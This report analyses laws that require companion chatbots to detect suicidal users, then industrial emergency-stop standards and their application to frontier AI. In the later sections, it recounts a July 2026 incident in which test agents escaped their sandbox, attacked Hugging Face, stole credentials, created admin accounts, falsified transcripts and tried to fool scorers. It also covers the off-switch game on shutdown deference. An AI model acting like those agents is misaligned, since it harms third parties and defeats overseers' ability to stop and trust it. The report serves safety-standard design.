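| Trigger | Extreme emotional swings; at the second level, a clear threat to life or health, or a major financial loss | User expresses suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
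| Required response | Calming content; at the second level, intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referral to a crisis service | A protocol with reasonable efforts to detect and address such statements, including referral to a crisis service |
| Record | Network logs; safety assessment sent to the provincial regulator; records of action on major risks | Published protocol; from July 2027, a yearly report that includes the number of referrals | No specific record |
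| Sanction | Warnings and correction orders; in serious cases, an order to stop the service and a fine of up to 200,000 yuan | Lawsuits by injured people, for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general |

The highest Chinese fine is about $30,000 at the exchange rate in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and it applies only if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. New York's penalty could reach that amount in two days. For a Chinese provider, an order to close the service is a greater threat than the fine. Singer and Sheehan point out that companies in California can choose how to reduce the risk but may have to pay damages if something goes wrong.

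All three laws also depend on what counts as a companion. The Chinese rules exclude customer service, factual questions and work assistants, unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction. According to Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a product sold as a work assistant could still be covered if it remembers employees' emotions and maintains a relationship with them. Hong Yanqing, a member of the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has proposed a more testable boundary, under which an interaction would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style".

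Some companies are removing their companion chatbots. Maynard, in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, reports that Tencent's Yuanbao removed its companion chatbots on 30 June, and that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen scheduled theirs for removal on 15 July. The removals mean that fewer conversations are covered, without reducing the number of people in distress. Some of these people may tell a general assistant instead, where the Chinese duty may not apply.

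### How a service detects a user at risk

Detection usually starts with a classifier that scores each message, or a stretch of conversation, for signs of suicidal thinking. If the score is moderate, the system might add contact details for a crisis line to the chatbot's reply. If it is higher, the system might send the conversation to a trained reviewer, who decides whether to contact anyone.

The classifier needs context because the same words can mean different things. "I can't go on" may come from a student with too much homework, a novelist writing dialogue or someone in danger. Warning signs may also be spread over several weeks, with no single message scoring high enough to trigger a response. Analyzing messages over a longer period helps, but the service then has to process more of the user's private history.

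Since September 2025, OpenAI has had people review signs of possible danger to teenagers. When its systems detect such signs on a teenager's account that is linked to a parent's, a small team examines the case and alerts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms.

The companies' published test results mostly measure the quality of the reply rather than the share of at-risk people the detector finds. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. This gap matters for companion chatbots because they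 are designed for long conversations.

Independent tests have found worse results:

- Pichowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, sent 29 chatbots messages that described a gradually rising risk of suicide. None of the chatbots met the researchers' original criteria for an adequate response, and 14 failed even a relaxed version. A common fault was the lack of a correct emergency number for the user's region.
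- McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, put 30 questions to three leading chatbots 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude answered all the questions that clinicians rated as very low risk and refused direct answers to all those rated very high, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between.
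- Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that crisis messages appeared more often when simulated patients mentioned no specific method of suicide than when they did. A specific method usually indicates greater danger, so the trigger was least reliable where it mattered most.

Developers have probably replaced or updated most of these systems since, so the exact rates are out of date. The Ramaswamy result is still a good reason to test the trigger itself, because a product can have a well-written crisis message that fails to appear.

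### How many people a takeover would need

OpenAI's figures give an idea of the scale. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In September 2026 it cited 1.2 billion weekly users. Together these give

0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000 people a week.

This is an illustration, since the figures are 11 months apart and the share may have changed. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a companion service might have a higher or lower rate. The table assumes that each person has one case per week and each staff member spends 30 hours a week on cases.

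| Response | Time per case | Hours a week | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated referral | None | 0 | 0 |
| An employee reads the conversation and decides | 10 minutes | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| An employee takes over the conversation | 30 minutes | 900,000 | 30,000 |

About 5,400 takeovers would be in progress at any moment, in dozens of languages. The table's figures are for a perfect detector, so false alarms would add to the workload, as they do for people who review software agents.

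A small provider's problem is staffing every hour of the week. At the same rate, a companion app with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 cases a week, or 75 hours of takeovers. But crises also happen at night, and keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours takes about six employees. That person could still be busy when a second user needs help.

A provider could send everyone an automated referral and have employees read only the most serious 5% of cases. For the large service, this would mean 90,000 cases a week and about 500 reviewers, which a company of that size could afford. But this depends on the detector ranking cases correctly, and McBain and colleagues found that chatbots were weakest at distinguishing the middle levels of risk.

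### Privacy, false alarms and silence

The privacy objection is that a service can detect a crisis only by inferring a user's mental state from intimate conversations. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, want Chinese providers to assess users' mental condition before offering highly immersive features. They recognise that these assessments contain sensitive personal information, which providers could leak, misuse or use to label people. They would therefore ban its use for commercial profiling and pricing, and let users contest an assessment with a human reviewer.

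Providers' systems already process every message to answer it, but storing a risk score and telling a relative are further intrusions. The Chinese rules make the duty to identify risks subject to the protection of privacy, but they do not specify what the provider may tell the emergency contact. A message such as "Please check on your sister now" would reveal much less than a transcript. The duty to supply a contact also applies to every user. At OpenAI's rate, about 670 users would have to give a relative's details for each one who showed explicit signs in a given week.

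The harm from a false alarm depends on how the service responds. A user who is shown a hotline number they don't need loses a few seconds, but an unnecessary call to a parent or partner could reveal a secret, or endanger the user if that person is violent. A service should therefore set a low threshold for referrals and a much higher one for contacting another person, and let adults choose and change who that person is.

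Some people may also stop confiding in the chatbot if they know it could alert their family. A Chinese schoolboy told Zhong that he liked talking to AI because he did not have to fear blame. Zhong cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese pupils in which almost half turned to AI when something troubled them. If those at risk become more guarded, the detector will miss more of them.

Supporters of a contact duty can point out that human counsellors also break confidentiality when a life is in immediate danger, and usually explain this limit at the start, as a chatbot could. That is a fair answer for imminent danger, but it does not show how many people would stay silent. Researchers could compare what users disclosed before and after 15 July 2026, although the comparison would be complicated because several large companion services were removed around that date. Until such evidence exists,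 the case for an automatic referral is much stronger than the case for contacting an adult's relatives without consent.

### Why the laws prescribe a protocol

To require a performance level, a legislator would have to define a missed case, but nobody has a complete list of the users who were at risk. Many people in danger never say so, and most people who mention suicide do not attempt it. Experts also disagree about the correct response; in OpenAI's evaluation, clinicians who judged the same replies agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases.

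The laws therefore require things officials can see, such as a published protocol or a safety assessment. California's yearly count of referrals looks more like a performance measure, but it is hard to interpret. A low count may mean that few users are in distress or that the detector misses most of them, and a high count may come from a dangerous service or a merely cautious one. The count would be more informative alongside the number of users and the detector's error rates on a common test.

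Yao Rong, an education scholar whom Zhong interviewed, similarly says of the Chinese rules that pop-up reminders and a mode for minors do not prove that a platform has met its responsibilities, because it also matters whether the platform acts effectively once it finds a risk.

Technical standards could fill part of this gap. By February 2026, the Chinese standards committee had called for proposals for an accompanying standard. In November, Ma (2026) wrote in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* that converting legal rules into parameters was still difficult, and asked which company in the supply chain a standard should address. A company that supplies only the underlying model may not know who the user is. The app's operator has the contact details and controls the screen, so it is the natural party to test.

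An assessor could open test accounts on the finished app and hold scripted conversations that several clinicians had rated in advance. The scripts would include explicit statements, gradual deterioration over many messages, and harmless uses of the same words. The standard could require a correct local crisis number in the next reply after an explicit statement. Where the law requires contact with a relative, the assessor could register a test phone, measure how many minutes the message takes to arrive, and leave it unanswered to see what the provider does next. Article 13 does not cover cases where the relative does not answer.

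## Stop functions from factory machines to frontier models

Stopping a system is the last resort when nobody responds to an alert in time or the person who responds cannot correct the system. Engineers have specified and tested stop functions for factory machines for decades, but developers of frontier models have no comparable standard. In July 2026, more than eleven days passed after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment before staff began to stop the tests.

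### How a factory machine stops

ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times, and that it override everything else the machine is doing. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The 2015 edition also sets a minimum reliability, equivalent to at most about three dangerous failures per million hours.

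IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop. The last column of the table applies them to software agents by analogy.

| Category | Machine | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its motors at once | The process ends at once |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then loses power | The agent completes or undoes its current operation, then the process ends |
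| 2 | Brakes under control and keeps its power | The agent pauses but keeps its memory and access rights |

An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power. A heavy saw blade may spin for a minute after losing power, so it is safer for the motor to brake the blade before the power is cut. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's records, a category 1 stop would also do less damage than a category 0 stop. The standard rules out category 2 for emergencies because it leaves the power on, so the machine can move again. By the same reasoning, pausing a dangerous agent is not enough if it keeps its passwords.

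Another standard, ISO 13855, relates stopping time to distance. A sensor that stops a machine when someone approaches must be at least this far from the moving parts:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*.

*K* is the person's speed, *T* is the total time the sensor and machine take to respond and stop, and *C* is an allowance for reaching past the sensor. The standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If stopping takes half a second, the sensor must be 0.8 metres plus *C* from the hazard. The time allowed for stopping therefore depends on how quickly harm could occur.

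### Machines that work without an operator

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, sets safety requirements for machinery. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command. If several machines work together, the stop controls must also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. An emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them, and is not required where it would not reduce the risk.

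For autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse truck, the regulation adds a "supervisory function" where relevant. A remote supervisor receives information from the machine and can stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, but can give no other orders. The information must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive. These provisions expressly require an intervention signal, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act lists a stop button but no alert.

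Remote-controlled machines must also stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a specified time, so a lost connection stops the machine. The regulation leaves that time limit to standards and manufacturers.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus also stopped the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including those on human oversight, into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. The draft standard on human oversight could therefore also apply to warehouse robots.

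### Why these stops work

An emergency stop acts outside the controller, the program that runs the machine. It uses its own wiring or a separate safety controller to cut the power that moves the machine. It works even if the program has crashed, and people can test it without understanding the program.

The designers also know the safe state, which for most machines is standing still with any raised load held in place. A person can see whether the machine has reached it. An automated car's minimum risk manoeuvre has these advantages only in part.

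A frontier model has neither advantage by default. Its developer may run thousands of copies in several data centres, and staff usually stop them with software commands sent over the same network the copies use. The developer may also not know what a copy has left behind, such as a password stored on another company's server.

### California's "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047 was the best-known attempt to require a stop function for frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The final text defined this as stopping the model's training and stopping the model and all its derivatives from operating, as long as the developer controlled them. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to shut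 down the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

Critics objected that a developer cannot recall copies of a model after publishing its weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else might delete. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the duty covered only copies in the developer's possession, and amendments made this limit explicit. The limit answered Li's objection, but it excluded stolen and published copies, which could be the most dangerous ones.

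The other objection was that a sudden shutdown could harm people who depend on services that use the model, such as patients in a hospital whose software relies on it. The bill required developers to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and left them to describe in advance when they would use the shutdown. This was a reasonable reply, because developers who can stop a model do not have to stop it carelessly. A staged stop like category 1 would reduce the risk further.

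The definition made clear what to test but gave no threshold, so "promptly" could mean a minute or a week. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size instead of by the risks of their uses.

Neither of the main state laws on frontier models since then revived the duty. Both require incident reports, which help regulators learn from an incident but do not end it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports.

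Uuk notes that the open letter on enforcing the EU AI Act calls on the Commission to enforce it fully, including by removing models from the market if necessary. Removal would have done little about the July 2026 attack, because the model that drove it was never on the market.

### The off-switch game

An external stop matters most if the system might resist, and in tests models have not always complied with instructions to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off.

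Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Deferring wins because the person knows something that the machine does not. If the person errs with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead only with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one slips through with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

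0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This is better than switching off if *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. Real reviewers may make one kind of error far more often than the other. Anthropic's testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through. If they also approved every good action, deferring to them would be worth 6 − 8 × 0.864, or about −0.9, so the machine should switch itself off.

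A machine has less to gain from deferring as it becomes more confident, and nothing to gain once it is certain. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the action being good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so deferring is better only if the person errs in fewer than about 9.5% of cases.

The model assumes that the machine's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, that it is uncertain what those preferences are, and that it treats the person's decision as evidence about them. If the machine instead receives +10 for finishing the task regardless of what the person thinks, it gets 10 by acting and at most 10 by deferring. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that deference can also fail if programmers give the machine a mistaken model of human values.

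The game shows which goals would make a machine accept a stop, but not how to train those goals into a language model, and assessors cannot yet read them from the weights. A standard therefore cannot rely on the machine's willingness to stop.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off and no direct internet access. But all the agents could reach Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

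Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. Agents joined although they recognised that the attack was outside their task, so they behaved more like the machine that is rewarded for finishing than the one that defers.

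The table follows OpenAI's technical report, except that the time of the last action against Hugging Face comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). All times are UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed, and the response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
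| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | An alert reported network scanning; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | An alert followed on 5 July; staff took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Extracted data from a Hugging Face production server | OpenAI reports no alert |
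| 13 July, 14:14 | Took their last recorded action against Hugging Face | Hugging Face had cut network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were attacking OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Had just solved one of the test's challenges | Staff began to stop the test runs |

OpenAI had several alerts before the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faults it for missing some and failing to act on others. Responders traced one alert, from 27 June, to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the test continued. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board even after the outage in July.

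OpenAI's eventual stop also came too late to protect Hugging Face, as it began six days after the last recorded action there. Hugging Face's automated monitoring had flagged the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK, and its security team cut the agents off. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues do not know. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a severe alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

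On 19 July, staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. Staff deleted that account more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. They also removed 21 other administrator accounts that agents had created.

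Finding every copy took longer still. According to OpenAI, all work involving the family of research models was reported shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July staff found another version still running. SB 1047 would have covered only copies under the developer's control, and OpenAI had difficulty accounting for all of those.

These times come mostly from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues worked at the company for six days and read unredacted records, but OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes were outside their scope.

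### What OpenAI plans to change

OpenAI uses monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after they flag something concerning. The most severe alerts will page someone at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers. This automatic stop resembles the validation signal for remote-controlled machines.

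If these deadlines had applied to the 19 July alert, the pause would have come by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. The rule would also have changed the 27 June decision if staff had classed that alert as severe, because the rule makes stopping the default and a responder has to justify letting the agents continue.

With a default of this kind, a laboratory that has 20 unresolved alerts a month, each pausing a test for two hours, loses 40 hours of testing. That is tolerable for internal experiments, but the same rule could repeatedly interrupt a public service used by hospitals. Staff might then classify fewer alerts as severe, much as people switch off permission prompts. For public services, a provider could first withdraw the model's access to risky tools, then stop the rest of the service in stages.

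### What a standard could measure

The machine standards and the July incident suggest four measurements.

| Measurement | Definition | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first forbidden action to an alert that reaches a person | About 11.5 days from the internet access of 8 July to the alert that led to the stop |
| Time to halt | From that alert until the last affected copy has stopped, including the time people take to decide | 5 hours 34 minutes until the first runs stopped |
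| Coverage | Share of running copies that the stop reaches | At least one version missed on 23 July |
| Independence | Whether the stop works against a model that tries to prevent it | Not tested |

As with a machine guard, the sum of the first two times must be shorter than the time until harm. How much time there is depends largely on what triggers the alarm. In July, about 76 hours passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first extraction of data from a Hugging Face production server. Once they could run commands there, they gained administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. An alarm triggered when an agent leaves its permitted environment therefore gives staff far more time than one triggered by visible damage.

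To test coverage, an assessor could hide harmless test runs among the provider's real ones and then order a stop. As in the trial for drivers, 299 successes without a failure would show a success rate of at least 99%, at 95% confidence. That is still weak assurance at the scale of OpenAI's tests, which launched tens of thousands of agents. Missing 1% of 20,000 would leave 200 running. The assessor should therefore also compare the provider's list of runs with the data centre's record of which chips are in use.

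Independence needs a harder test, because the July agents gained administrator rights over a cluster and stole credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, the kind of access that would let them interfere with a stop. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. The two accounts may refer to different records, but an assessor should not have to depend on either kind. The assessor could give a test agent administrator rights over its own cluster, instruct it to keep running, and check from outside whether the stop still works.

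A clause could combine these measurements:

1. If no authorised person has confirmed within 30 minutes of a severe alert that the activity is safe, it shall stop automatically.
2. Within five minutes of a stop command, every affected copy under the provider's control shall have ended and lost its network access and passwords.
3. The stop shall not require the model's cooperation, and shall use accounts and network connections that the model cannot reach.
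4. An independent assessor shall test the stop twice a year without notice, including against an agent instructed to resist it.

The numbers are illustrative, and a provider of public services would need a longer limit in the second item so that it could stop in stages. The provider would also have to keep a complete list of running copies, which OpenAI evidently lacked in July. The drills would use some computing time, but they require no advance in interpretability, because an assessor can time a stop without knowing why the agent misbehaved.

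A provider cannot apply the clause's stop to published or stolen weights. For published weights, its last chance to do so is before release, so a standard could require a stricter safety assessment then.
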